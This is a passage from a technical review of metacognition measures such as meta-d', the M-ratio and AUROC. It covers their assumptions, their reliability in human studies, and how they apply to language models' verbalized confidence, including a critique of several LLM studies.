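Model A has no bias towards "yes" or "no". When an observer does have a bias, the fit needs a rule for placing the criterion of an ideal observer with a different d'. Maniscalco and Lau keep the *relative criterion*, *c*' = *c*/d', at its observed value. In their example, d' is 3 and *c* is 1, which is two thirds of the way from the midpoint to the mean for "yes". If d' falls to 1, keeping *c*' fixed moves the criterion to 0.33, again two thirds of the way. Leaving the criterion at 1 would put it well beyond the new mean for "yes" of 0.5, and the observer would appear much more biased towards "no".

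An observer may also require stronger evidence to give high confidence to a "yes" than to a "no". Meta-d' counts this difference as bias, because the fit places the confidence criteria for each answer separately, whereas AUROC counts it as a loss of sensitivity. Maniscalco and Lau give an example with a d' of 2. With confidence criteria at −1 and 1, the observer gives high confidence to 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones. With criteria at −1.5 and 0.76, it still gives high confidence to 14% of wrong answers, but to only 54% of right ones. They leave open which treatment is better. AUROC is more relevant for an operator who applies a single confidence threshold to every answer, because the difference makes that threshold worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

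### Ratios of 1, below 1 and above 1

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as an ideal observer's would, given the same task performance. A ratio below 1 means that some of the evidence behind the answers did not inform the confidence ratings. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of that evidence.

Both noise in the evidence used for confidence and confidence criteria that drift from one question to the next lower the M-ratio, so the ratio does not identify the cause of the loss. A language model that detected its errors well but used confidence words and numbers inconsistently could have the same M-ratio as one that detected them poorly.

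A ratio above 1 means that confidence reflects information that the answers did not. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) suggests hunches, processing after the decision, and knowledge of other influences on performance as possible sources. A language model might also have a ratio above 1 if it checked its answer before rating its confidence but could no longer change the answer.

Model A's ratio of 1.32, like its AUROC, could also come entirely from a mix of easy and hard questions. Its d' of 1.68 would then be an average over the two sets. The fit assumes an ideal observer for whom all questions are equally hard, and that observer needs a higher d' to match Model A's ratings. A ratio above 1 is therefore a reason to check the question mix before concluding that a model has extra insight.

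The M-ratio also doesn't measure how useful a model's confidence is. Maniscalco and Lau compare two observers whose meta-d' is 1, where the first has a d' of 1 and the second a d' of 2. Their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well, but the first has an M-ratio of 1 and the second has 0.5. A researcher who wants to know how completely each observer uses its evidence should compare the ratios, but an operator who wants to withhold doubtful answers gains nothing from the first observer's higher ratio and should prefer the second because it makes fewer errors to begin with. Trinh, Pham and colleagues, in *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, accordingly use meta-d' itself to help a system learn which of several models to trust.

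### Near chance and near perfect accuracy

When d' is close to zero, the M-ratio divides by a small and uncertain number. Suppose an ideal observer has a true d' of 0.2, which corresponds to 54% accuracy. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error of its estimated d' is about 0.18. If the estimated meta-d' were always 0.2, a d' estimate one standard error too high (0.38) would give an M-ratio of about 0.5, and one that was one standard error too low (0.02) would give a ratio of 10. A d' estimate below zero would make the ratio negative.

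Some researchers therefore report the difference, meta-d' − d', which does not become extreme when d' is small. Others take the logarithm of the ratio, so that ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally far from 1. The logarithm is undefined for ratios of zero or below, so it can't be used for a model whose confidence is uninformative or reversed.

When accuracy is nearly perfect, there are too few errors to fit meta-d' well. In 1,000 questions, an unbiased observer makes about 67 errors at a d' of 3, 23 at a d' of 4, and six at a d' of 5. A five-point confidence scale divides these errors among ten cells, five for each answer, and many of the cells will be empty. If the model makes no errors on questions whose correct answer is "yes", its hit rate is 100% and d' itself is infinite until the researcher adjusts the counts. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral models on three tasks.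 On one task they measured d' values above 3 and used 20,000 sentences for each estimate, twice as many as on the other two.

A model that always gives the same confidence rating leaves empty cells at any accuracy. If Model B had taken the 200-question test, it would have used only one rating. Every value of meta-d' would fit its ratings equally well, because an ideal observer with any d' can place its cut-offs so that every answer gets the same rating. Meta-d' would therefore have no definite value, although AUROC would be 0.5.

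A common adjustment for empty cells can hide this problem. In his simulations, Fleming added 0.25 to every cell before the standard fits. Doing the same for Model B, on a scale with two ratings, makes the unused rating appear more common among errors, because 0.25 is a larger share of the 20 wrong answers of each kind than of the 80 right ones. If the unused rating is the lower one, Model B gets an M-ratio of about 1, the score of an ideal observer, and if it is the higher one, the M-ratio is negative. A researcher should therefore check the counts before trusting a fitted ratio for a model that puts nearly all its answers at one confidence value.

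### What hierarchical Bayesian estimation adds

A standard fit returns a single best value of meta-d' for each person or model. Fleming's HMeta-d returns a probability distribution over possible values, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. It is also hierarchical, meaning that it estimates a group and its members together. A member with few or noisy data then has less influence on the group's estimate, and the other members' data help to constrain that member's M-ratio. HMeta-d also handles empty cells without adding anything to the counts.

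Fleming compared the methods by simulating groups of 20 people with known M-ratios, each answering between 20 and 400 questions. When each person answered fewer than 100 questions, the standard fits tended to misestimate the ratio if d' was low or the confidence criteria were extreme. With fewer than about 200 questions, significance tests based on those fits produced too many false positives, meaning significant differences from the true ratio. HMeta-d kept the false positive rate acceptably low with as few as about 50 questions. With about 20 questions and a high d', all the methods overestimated the ratio.

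HMeta-d starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values chosen before the data are analysed, which is centred on a ratio of 1. Fleming checked whether the prior explained the method's good results by repeating the simulations with true ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, and the method still recovered them in most cases. But the prior has much more influence when the data contain almost no information, as with Model B. The estimate could then lie near 1 with a wide interval, which would mislead a reader who saw only the central value. The group model also uses the logarithm of the ratio, so it cannot represent negative ratios.

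Pooling works well when a study has many similar units with few questions each, such as one model tested on dozens of topics. It is harder to justify for a handful of unrelated language models, because their ratios may not come from a common distribution. With thousands of questions per model, pooling matters less, and the main benefit of the hierarchical fit is the interval it gives for each ratio.

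### What the calculation assumes

In *Optimal Metacognitive Decision Strategies in Signal Detection Theory*, Maniscalco, Charles and Peters describe the standard theory as a model of binary classification based on a continuous, one-dimensional variable. The task must therefore offer two alternatives that exist independently of the observer's answer, such as a sentence with or without a deletion. "Right" and "wrong" do not qualify, because they depend on that answer.

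Evidence must also lie on a single dimension, from strongly favouring "no" to strongly favouring "yes". A language model might answer from what it remembers about a subject but base its confidence on how familiar the question's wording is. Meta-d' would still summarize how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but an M-ratio of 0.7 would no longer mean that 30% of the evidence used for the answer was lost in the confidence rating.

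The usual calculation also assumes that the two evidence distributions have equal variances. Servajean and Servajean note that this assumption is more plausible when the observer sees both alternatives and chooses between them than when it judges one item at a time.

### The z-ROC slope as a test of equal variances

To test the assumption, a researcher makes the observer shift its criterion, for example by changing the penalty for a wrong "yes", and records the type 1 hit and false alarm rates each time. If the evidence is normally distributed, converting both rates with *z* puts the points on a straight line, called the z-ROC:

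*z*(hit rate) = (σ₁ ÷ σ₂) × *z*(false alarm rate) + (μ₂ − μ₁) ÷ σ₂

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the evidence when the truth is "no", and μ₂ and σ₂ are those when it is "yes". The slope is σ₁/σ₂, so it is 1 if the variances are equal and below 1 if the evidence varies more when the truth is "yes".

For a language model, a prompt can supply the penalty. Servajean and Servajean shifted their models' criteria by describing one kind of error as risky. But in some conditions d' also changed, by as much as 41%, and points with different d' values do not belong on the same line.

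A quicker way to estimate the slope is to use confidence ratings, treating each boundary between ratings as a shifted criterion. But the slope then depends on metacognition as well as on the evidence. Maniscalco and Lau simulated observers with unequal variances and found that an equal-variance model with different metacognitive sensitivity for "yes" and "no" answers fitted the data well. The reverse was also true, so a slope from confidence ratings can't show which explanation is right. In *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, Maniscalco withdrew an earlier default setting that used such slopes. He now recommends assuming equal variances unless the researcher has measured the slope without confidence ratings.

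The z-ROC slopes available for language models are of another kind, because Cacioli calculated them from type 2 hit and false alarm rates, using average token log-probability as the confidence measure. These slopes compare the spread of confidence among wrong answers with the spread among right answers. A first analysis in March 2026 treated three models as "signal detectors" and found that all the slopes were below 1.

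Cacioli has since revised the correctness labels. The original scoring program often marked a right answer wrong when it appeared inside a longer sentence. Compared with 1,200 human judgments, it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The July 2026 version uses a corrected program, although 18.4% of the answers it marks wrong are actually right. The table shows the slopes on 5,000 trivia questions. The March analysis divided the confidence range into bins of equal width, while the later analyses used bins with equal numbers of answers.

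| Model | March 2026 | Later bins, old labels | Later bins, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | not tested | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3-Base | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Correcting the labels changed the slopes by at most 0.04. The difference between the first two columns is much larger and probably comes mostly from the bins. For Llama-3-Base, this difference reversed the conclusion about whether right or wrong answers had more variable confidence. The order of the models was more stable and was the same on a second set of 3,000 questions.

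These slopes do not test the equal-variance assumption behind meta-d', which concerns the evidence for two possible correct answers. Open trivia questions have no fixed pair of answers. Even on a task that does, equal variances would not require a type 2 slope of 1. For the ideal observer with a d' of 2 and equal variances, confidence criteria at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 from the midpoint give a type 2 slope of about 0.8, because confidence varies less among its errors than among its right answers. Mistral-Instruct's slope of 0.78 is therefore not a sign that the underlying evidence has unequal variances.

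## How well the corrected measures hold up in human data

Dividing meta-d' by d' corrects for task performance if people judge their answers as signal detection theory assumes. Rahnev tested whether such corrections work in practice, using 17 measures of metacognition and six datasets with more than 1,000 people in total. In each dataset, people did a perceptual task with two choices, such as deciding which of two boxes contained more dots. They also rated their confidence in every choice.

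Five of the measures don't correct for performance: meta-d', AUROC, gamma, phi and the *confidence gap*, which is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. The gap is simple, but it depends on how much of the confidence scale a model uses. It is 17.5 points for Model A and 2 points for Model C, although the two models have equal metacognitive sensitivity.

Each of these five has a ratio version and a difference version. For AUROC, Rahnev took a person's d' and criteria and calculated the AUROC that an ideal observer with the same values would have. On the 200-question version of its test, Model A has an observed AUROC of 0.75 and an expected one of 0.693. Dividing the first by the second gives an AUROC ratio of 1.08, and subtracting the second from the first gives an AUROC difference of 0.06. The M-ratio and the M-difference (meta-d' − d') are calculated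 the same way, because an ideal observer's meta-d' equals its d'. The last two measures, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, come from models of how noise enters confidence.

### Corrupting a few ratings on purpose

Rahnev tested whether the measures respond to metacognitive ability by corrupting a small share of the ratings, lowering confidence by one point on correct answers and raising it by one point on wrong ones. A valid measure should then fall, and all 17 did. In one dataset, altering 2% of the trials lowered average meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6% lowered it to 0.72.

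Dividing the size of the fall by the measure's standard deviation across batches of unaltered trials also gives the measure's precision. Altering 2% of trials lowered scores by an average of 0.35 standard deviations in batches of 50 trials and 1.04 in batches of 400. Sixteen measures had similar precision, while meta-uncertainty had little more than half as much. For comparison, altering one right and one wrong answer would lower Model A's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.72, a drop of about half the random error expected on 100 questions.

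This test is easy to pass. Even the Brier score, which does not isolate sensitivity, would pass it, because every alteration moves a confidence value further from the truth.

### What an easier task does to the scores

Rahnev used three datasets to compare scores on easier and harder trials of the same task. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. A positive value means the score was higher on the easier trials.

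| Measure | Uncorrected | Ratio version | Difference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| AUROC | 2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Phi | 1.34 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Confidence gap | 1.81 | −0.23 | −0.55 |

Meta-d' is therefore as affected by accuracy as AUROC is, unless it is divided by d'. This correction is possible because the two measures share the same units, but a paper that reports meta-d' alone has not corrected for accuracy.

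Sherman and Seth (2024), in *Knowing that you know that you know?*, show how this dependence on accuracy can produce a finding. Thirty people judged numbers of dots in pairs of trials, then picked the trial on which they thought their confidence had better matched their performance. AUROC was 0.04 higher on the picked trials, while the M-ratio was about the same. But accuracy was also 8 percentage points higher on the picked trials. When Sherman and Seth equalized accuracy, the difference in AUROC shrank to 0.01. The M-ratio then became higher on the picked trials, a difference they considered a likely artefact.

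The difference versions overcorrect. If someone's meta-d' is always 80% of their d', their M-difference is −0.2 at a d' of 1 and −0.4 at a d' of 2, even though their efficiency is the same. Rahnev advises against using differences to correct for performance. Differences can still serve as a check when d' is too low for stable ratios, because they are biased in the opposite direction from the uncorrected measures.

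The AUROC ratio has a different flaw. An observer whose confidence is uninformative has an AUROC of 0.5, not 0, so its ratio still changes with d'. With finely graded ratings, that ratio would fall from about 0.76 at a d' of 1 to 0.63 at a d' of 2, because an ideal observer's AUROC rises with d'. This may be why the AUROC ratio depended on performance more than the other ratios did.

*Measuring metacognitive performance*, by Matthias Guggenmos (2021), compares people instead of difficulty levels. It uses the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments, and limits most analyses to 1,757 people with at least 400 trials and a d' above 0.5. For each additional unit of d', the M-ratio was 0.08 lower and the M-difference 0.17 lower. Hierarchical estimates of the M-ratio depended more strongly on d', falling by 0.19 per unit. Dividing by d' can create such a correlation by chance, because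 an overestimate of d' makes the M-ratio too small, so Guggenmos calculated d' from one half of each person's trials and the M-ratio from the other half.

A simulation by Guggenmos suggests that noise in confidence reports can make the M-ratio depend on performance. He added random noise to an ideal observer's confidence reports without changing its answers. With no added noise, the M-ratio stayed at 1 whatever the performance, and with completely random reports it stayed at 0. With moderate noise, it dropped towards 0 as performance approached chance, and it also declined slightly when d' was above about 2.

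*Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* calls the dependence of M-ratio on d' in Guggenmos's human data negligible, which is reasonable when everyone performs at a similar level. But between two observers with d' values of 1 and 3, a slope of −0.08 would produce a difference in M-ratio of 0.16, a fifth of the typical human value of 0.8. The slope may also reflect a real relationship, since people who put more effort into the task might have less effort left for judging their answers.

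### Why a shift in confidence changed AUROC

Rahnev also simulated a shift towards higher confidence. The answers stayed the same, so accuracy did too.

| Measure | Uncorrected | Ratio version | Difference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d' | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| AUROC | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gamma | −0.61 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Phi | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Confidence gap | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

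The simulated shift had an effect of 0.51 on AUROC because it changed how confidence ranks the answers, which is all that AUROC depends on. The shift used a method from *Examining the robustness of the relationship between metacognitive efficiency and metacognitive bias* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2021) that converts a four-point scale into two different three-point scales. In the low-confidence version, ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 1, 2 and 3. In the high-confidence version, they become 1, 2, 3 and 3. Each version merges two ratings, so some answers that had different ranks become tied.

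A three-point scale shows how this affects AUROC. Suppose a model gives ratings of 1, 2 and 3 to 8, 32 and 40 of its right answers, and to 12, 4 and 4 of its wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.76. Merging the two lower ratings reduces this to 0.65, because the boundary between 1 and 2 is the most informative, while merging the two upper ratings reduces it only to 0.75. The model would seem to judge its answers better when it was more confident, although the only difference is which distinction the recoding discarded. Rahnev notes that scores in the human data were slightly higher after recoding than before, so lost detail may not explain everything there.

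The AUROC ratio largely avoids the problem. Its denominator is the AUROC of an ideal observer who uses the same merged ratings, so merging affects both the numerator and the denominator.

The effects on meta-d' and the M-ratio are harder to dismiss. The fit accounts for where the confidence criteria lie, so an ideal observer would have the same meta-d' with either version of the scale, but people's meta-d' differed between the two. Xue and colleagues also found that people's unaltered average confidence correlated weakly with their M-ratios in two tasks (0.13 and 0.16) and hardly at all in a third (0.02).

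Evidence about bias towards one of the two answers is thinner. In the only suitable dataset, changing the rewards or the frequency of each answer had no significant effect on any of the 17 measures, but only ten people took part.

### Modelling the noise in confidence

One explanation for the effect on meta-d' is that high confidence ratings are noisier than low ones. Shekhar and Rahnev built a model on this idea in *The Nature of Metacognitive Inefficiency in Perceptual Decision Making*. Standard signal detection theory treats a person's confidence cut-offs as fixed, but in their model the cut-offs vary from trial to trial, following a lognormal distribution, by an amount set by a parameter called *meta-noise*. That distribution keeps each cut-off on its own side of the point where the answer changes, and makes stricter cut-offs vary more. Merging the top two ratings therefore removes a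 noisier boundary than merging the bottom two.

*Meta-uncertainty* comes from a model called CASANDRE. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* describes confidence in this model as depending on the distance between the evidence and the decision criterion, divided by the person's own estimate of how noisy the evidence is. Meta-uncertainty measures how uncertain that estimate is.

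Shekhar and Rahnev found that meta-noise did not depend on confidence level or task difficulty. In Rahnev's wider test it depended slightly on both, with effects (Cohen's d) of −0.29 for easier tasks and −0.21 for higher confidence. The corresponding effects for meta-uncertainty were 0.06 and 0.27. Meta-uncertainty's low precision makes these effects look smaller, because noise in a measure reduces Cohen's d.

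The quality of both measures depends on their underlying models, and researchers have not agreed on which model to use. Shekhar (2023) fitted several models to data from three large experiments. The lognormal model fitted best in two of them and a different model fitted best in the third. A new combination of two models did better than either on all three. Unlike the M-ratio, models of this kind can handle several difficulty levels in one analysis. But meta-noise and meta-uncertainty can't be negative, so they can't represent someone whose confidence contains more information than the original decision.

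Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default, with meta-noise as a check when confidence differs, because the two err in opposite directions.

### Reliability within a day and between days

A measure used to compare individuals must give each person a similar score when repeated. Rahnev calculated scores from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials separately and correlated them across people. This split-half correlation was above 0.83 for every measure with 100 trials in each half, but averaged only 0.42 with 50.

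Correlations between scores from different days were much lower. The M-ratio's test-retest reliability was 0.23 with 100 trials a day and 0.42 with 400. The confidence gap was the most reliable, at 0.75 with 400 trials, but this may reflect stable habits in how people use the confidence scale, since the reliability of average confidence was above 0.86. AUROC and the other uncorrected measures were also more reliable than the M-ratio, perhaps because task performance itself was stable. These figures come from one dataset of 70 people tested over six days.

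The M-ratio is probably noisier than its split-half figures suggest, because they are hard to reconcile with the test-retest figures and with each other. If the M-ratio had little noise at 100 trials and people's metacognition changed from day to day, more trials would barely raise the correlation between days, but it almost doubled. Split-half reliability also rises more than expected between 50 and 100 trials. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard rule for how reliability grows with test length, predicts a rise from 0.42 to about 0.60, but the reported average at 100 trials is 0.86.

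Guggenmos found more noise. The split-half correlation for the M-ratio was at most 0.6 below 400 trials, about 0.7 at 400 to 600, and 0.85 at 600 to 800. Guggenmos calls this test-retest reliability, although both halves came from the same data collection. Rahnev attributes the lower figures to datasets that mix different conditions. Reliability also rose with accuracy, from 0.4 at 60% correct to about 0.8 at 80% correct in Guggenmos's simulations with 400 to 600 trials.

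### Which results carry over to language models

Rahnev and Guggenmos studied people, so any conclusions about language models are largely inference. Random noise should matter less, because a model can answer tens of thousands of questions. If precision keeps growing with the square root of the number of trials, a 2% corruption that lowers a score by one standard deviation at 400 trials would lower it by about seven standard deviations at 20,000. But a larger test does not remove systematic errors. Guggenmos warns that in large samples even a weak dependence on performance can produce a spurious finding. The M-ratio's slope of −0.08 could therefore matter more for language models than its poor reliability in people, particularly because models can differ greatly in d'.

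Test-retest reliability has no exact equivalent for language models, since an unchanged model does not vary from day to day. A comparable test would reword the prompt and check whether the models' ranking stayed the same. In people, the way of asking for confidence affected reliability. Across the studies Guggenmos analysed, the M-ratio's reliability averaged 0.83 when people gave their answer and confidence together, and 0.51 when they gave confidence afterwards. Whether the M-ratio is also more reliable when language models give both in one reply would need a separate test.

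Confidence that clusters on a few values is a more serious obstacle. Rahnev excluded people who gave the same confidence rating on more than 85% of trials, because the scores of such people can be unstable. The same rule would exclude the small language models mentioned earlier that gave their top confidence to at least 87% of answers. Rahnev also excluded people with accuracy above 95%, a level that strong models often exceed on older benchmarks.

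Clustering could also make the AUROC ratio misleading. Suppose a model with 80% accuracy gives its top confidence rating to 95% of its answers. An ideal observer with the same accuracy and the same share of top ratings would have an AUROC of only about 0.54. If the model's confidence didn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at all, its AUROC would be 0.5, but its ratio would still be 0.92. Model B would get a ratio of exactly 1, since an ideal observer that used only one rating would also have an AUROC of 0.5.

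The recoding results probably apply directly to language models. Grouping verbalized confidence into bins for the meta-d' fit merges values much as Xue and colleagues merged ratings. The choice of bins could therefore change the M-ratio even when the model's replies stay the same, so a researcher should try more than one grouping.

Human findings are hardest to apply to language models when the comparison is between different tasks. Changing the contrast of an image changes a task's difficulty but leaves it otherwise the same. Rahnev limits the argument for ignoring difficulty to changes of this sort, because a different task may place different demands on metacognition. When a language model's scores on arithmetic and history are compared, both the difficulty and the kind of task differ. Servajean and Servajean point out that if efficiency differs greatly between tasks, results from one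 task are weak evidence about a model's metacognition in general.

People's metacognitive efficiency carries over between tasks to some extent. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) gave 181 people four two-choice tasks that tested memory for word pairs, general knowledge, visual perception and mental manipulation of letters and numbers. M-ratios correlated significantly in five of the six pairs of tasks. Each task had only 40 questions, so the result relies on hierarchical estimation.

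For language models, the evidence is mixed. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Cacioli in which the M-ratio varied substantially between four subject areas within each of four models. But that work used trivia questions, and Cacioli has since replaced the M-ratio because open questions do not offer two fixed alternatives.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) compares 20 models on six different sets of tasks. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the six sets rank the models, was 0.54. That corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.16 between sets. The paper attributes the low alpha to metacognition being partly specific to each kind of task, but noisy scores within each set would also lower it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to split each set in half and check how closely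 the models' scores on the two halves agree.

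## Open-ended and many-choice questions, where meta-d' lacks a basis

Meta-d' and the M-ratio require a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a word has been deleted from a sentence. Most test questions for language models have more than two. "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has one right answer and countless wrong ones, and a multiple-choice question usually has four options. Some researchers calculate an M-ratio for such questions anyway, some rewrite the questions, and some use a measure from information theory that doesn't require d'.

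### Why a free answer has no d'

d' compares two groups of questions that a researcher can tell apart without looking at the model's answers. In one group the truth is "yes", and in the other it is "no". Open questions don't form two such groups, because each has its own right answer. Nor is there a response that means the same thing on every question. As Cacioli points out for trivia questions, there is no trial without a signal, and the model always produces an answer.

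Accuracy alone doesn't determine d' for these questions. On a two-choice task, an unbiased observer with 80% accuracy has a d' of 1.68, but this assumes that a guess is right half the time. With four options a guess is right a quarter of the time, so 80% accuracy requires a higher d'. Signal detection theory can supply that value if all the wrong options are equally plausible to the model, but the standard meta-d' fit still assumes an ideal observer with only two responses. With an open question, nobody knows how many wrong answers were plausible to the model.

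### "Right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli

A common workaround is to treat right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus and confidence as the response, with high confidence counting as "right" and low confidence as "wrong". Model A gave high confidence to 75% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, so its d' would be *z*(0.75) − *z*(0.25) = 1.35.

This score is called type 2 d', and Fleming and Lau reject its assumptions. *Waves of visibility*, a study in which people chose among four alternatives, used it as a measure of metacognition, with "seen" and "not seen" reports in place of high and low confidence. Type 2 d' describes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones at one threshold, not how well the model performs the task. On the harder test where Model A got only 40% right, its type 2 d' would still be 1.35, so dividing by type 2 d' can't correct for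 a difference in accuracy.

Type 2 d' also still depends on metacognitive bias. The ideal observer from the yes-or-no task, with a true d' of 2, has a type 2 d' of 1.12 if it reports high confidence whenever the evidence is at least 0.5 from the criterion. Its type 2 d' rises to 1.30 if it requires a distance of 1, and to 1.42 if it requires 1.5. The observer has the same evidence and judges it equally well in all three cases.

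To get an M-ratio, the researcher then fits meta-d' to the finer confidence levels within the "high" and "low" groups, so d' and meta-d' both come from one table of correctness by confidence. If confidence is normally distributed among right answers and among wrong ones, with equal spread, the boundary between "high" and "low" lies on the same scale as the finer boundaries, and the fitted meta-d' equals d'. The ratio is 1 whether d' is 0.2 or 3, so a model whose confidence hardly separates its right answers from its wrong ones gets the same apparently ideal score as one whose confidence separates them well.

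A ratio other than 1 reflects the shape of the two distributions. Model A has only two confidence values, so the split into "high" and "low" leaves only one value on each side, and meta-d' has no definite value. Suppose the model randomly replaced 95% with 94% or 96%, and 60% with 59% or 61%. The new distinctions would contain no information about correctness, so in a large sample the fitted meta-d' and the M-ratio would both be 0, while AUROC would stay at 0.75. The M-ratios in Cacioli's data showed a similar dependence on shape, closely following the slopes of the type 2 z-ROC curves (a rank correlation of 0.95).

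Servajean and Servajean are less strict. They write that researchers can apply meta-d' to open questions by relabeling responses as correct or incorrect, but that some of its assumptions may then fail. They prefer meta-d' wherever it applies, and elsewhere advise caution when comparing conditions that differ in performance or bias. Relabeling can yield a usable description of sensitivity, such as type 2 d' at a stated threshold. But researchers use the M-ratio mainly to compare models with different accuracy, and the relabeled version does not correct for accuracy.

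### Round-number confidence and six models' M-ratios

Dai and Wang report M-ratios for six models that answered 1,000 MMLU questions, 1,319 school math problems from GSM8K and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. Each model gave its answer and a confidence value in the same reply. The math answers were free-form numbers and the MMLU questions had four options, so neither set was limited to two fixed alternatives.

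The printed definitions are:

d' = *z*(share of right answers with confidence above *t*) − *z*(share of wrong answers with confidence above *t*)

meta-d' = *z*(share of right answers with confidence above *t*) − *z*(share of wrong answers with confidence above *t*)

The formulas for d' and meta-d' have identical right-hand sides. Both use only confidence and correctness, so both give a type 2 d'. Dai and Wang set *t* at 90% or 95% of the scale for meta-d', and for d' they refer to the model's "own Type-1 decision criterion" without saying how they derive it from confidence. If *t* were the same in both formulas, every M-ratio would be 1. The published ratios run from 0.62 to 0.92, so the calculation must have differed from the printed one. If it used two thresholds, the ratio compares two points on the same type 2 ROC curve.

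The last column of the table divides each meta-d' by its M-ratio to recover the d' that the calculation must have used.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Meta-d' | M-ratio | Implied d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.08 | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 76% | 0.11 | 0.84 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 2.01 |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 0.13 | 0.82 | 1.51 | 0.78 | 1.94 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 72% | 0.13 | 0.80 | 1.52 | 0.76 | 2.00 |
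| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 0.15 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 0.74 | 1.92 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 0.17 | 0.74 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 1.97 |

The implied d' is close to 2 for every model, although accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. On a two-choice task, those accuracies would correspond to d' values of about 0.9 to 1.8. The M-ratio here is therefore roughly meta-d' divided by 2, with no correction for performance. It ranks the models exactly as AUROC does, and ECE gives the same order apart from one tie. The M-ratio and AUROC both summarize the same table of confidence and correctness, so the agreement among the three metrics does not amount to three independent confirmations.

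The finding that three values cover at least 78% of each model's answers doesn't depend on any of this, because it only requires counting replies. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. The most common value was 90 for the two LLaMA models, 95 for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B, and 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-30B. When GPT-5.2 wrote 95, it was right 85% of the time.

Dai and Wang also tried scales on which round numbers would be less natural. GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of five 94% of the time on the usual scale, 77% on a scale from 0 to 73, and 58% on one from 3 to 38, where multiples of five make up only 7 of the 36 allowed values. On that last scale, 9% of GPT-5.2's replies and 21% of Qwen3-30B's were clearly outside the permitted range. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made multiples of five only slightly less common. These results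 support Dai and Wang's view that the number a model writes partly reflects which numbers are common in text.

### Whether a scale from 0 to 20 is better

Dai and Wang recommend asking for confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100. In the comparison of these two scales, which added a seventh model, every model had a higher M-ratio on the shorter scale, and the average rose from 0.76 to 0.82. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the M-ratio was 0.03 higher on the shorter scale at each of three temperatures and with each of three prompts.

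Those repeated checks all used the same formula, so they can't rule out a problem with it. One likely problem is the fixed threshold. Dai and Wang convert all scales to a range from 0 to 1 before applying it, so the same reply can count as high confidence on one scale and low on another. For example, 95 is above the 90% threshold on the usual scale, but it is only 87.5% of the way up a scale from 60 to 100, which they also tested. GPT-5.2's M-ratio dropped from 0.92 to 0.69 on that scale. Dai and Wang attribute such drops to models that keep their answers near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. But the score could also change for a model that kept writing 95 for the same answers, even if its confidence still ranked them the same way.

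The 0–20 scale also had a lower ECE for all six main models, but this is only weak independent support because most of the advantage disappears when the bins contain equal numbers of answers.

| Model on MMLU | Type of bin | ECE, 0–100 scale | ECE, 0–20 scale | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Equal width | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | Equal number | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.003 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | Equal width | 0.115 | 0.082 | 0.033 |
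| LLaMA-4-Maverick | Equal number | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.003 |

AUROC for each scale would answer the question more directly, but Dai and Wang report it only for the usual scale. Some of their averages also conflict with their results for individual datasets. They give Qwen3-30B's average accuracy as 68%, but its scores on the three datasets are 72%, 62% and 58%, which average 64%. The case for the shorter scale is therefore weak, although anyone who collects verbalized confidence could easily test it.

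### Turning multiple-choice questions into pairs

In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues obtain a real d' by splitting each multiple-choice question into two-option questions. They pair the correct option with each wrong option in turn, so a four-option question becomes three. They also ask each of these with the options reversed, to balance out any preference for the first position. Whether A or B is correct is then independent of the model's response, as meta-d' requires, and they calculate d' from ordinary hit and false alarm rates.

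Wang and colleagues then fit a second d' to the confidence ratings, much as in the usual meta-d' fit, and divide it by the observed d', so their score is effectively an M-ratio. Their procedure differs from the standard one in two details. It minimizes squared differences instead of maximizing the likelihood, and it fixes the type 1 criterion at its observed value, whereas the standard fit fixes the criterion relative to d'. They also require accuracy to rise with each confidence rating, but with equal variances and balanced questions, any positive d' guarantees this.

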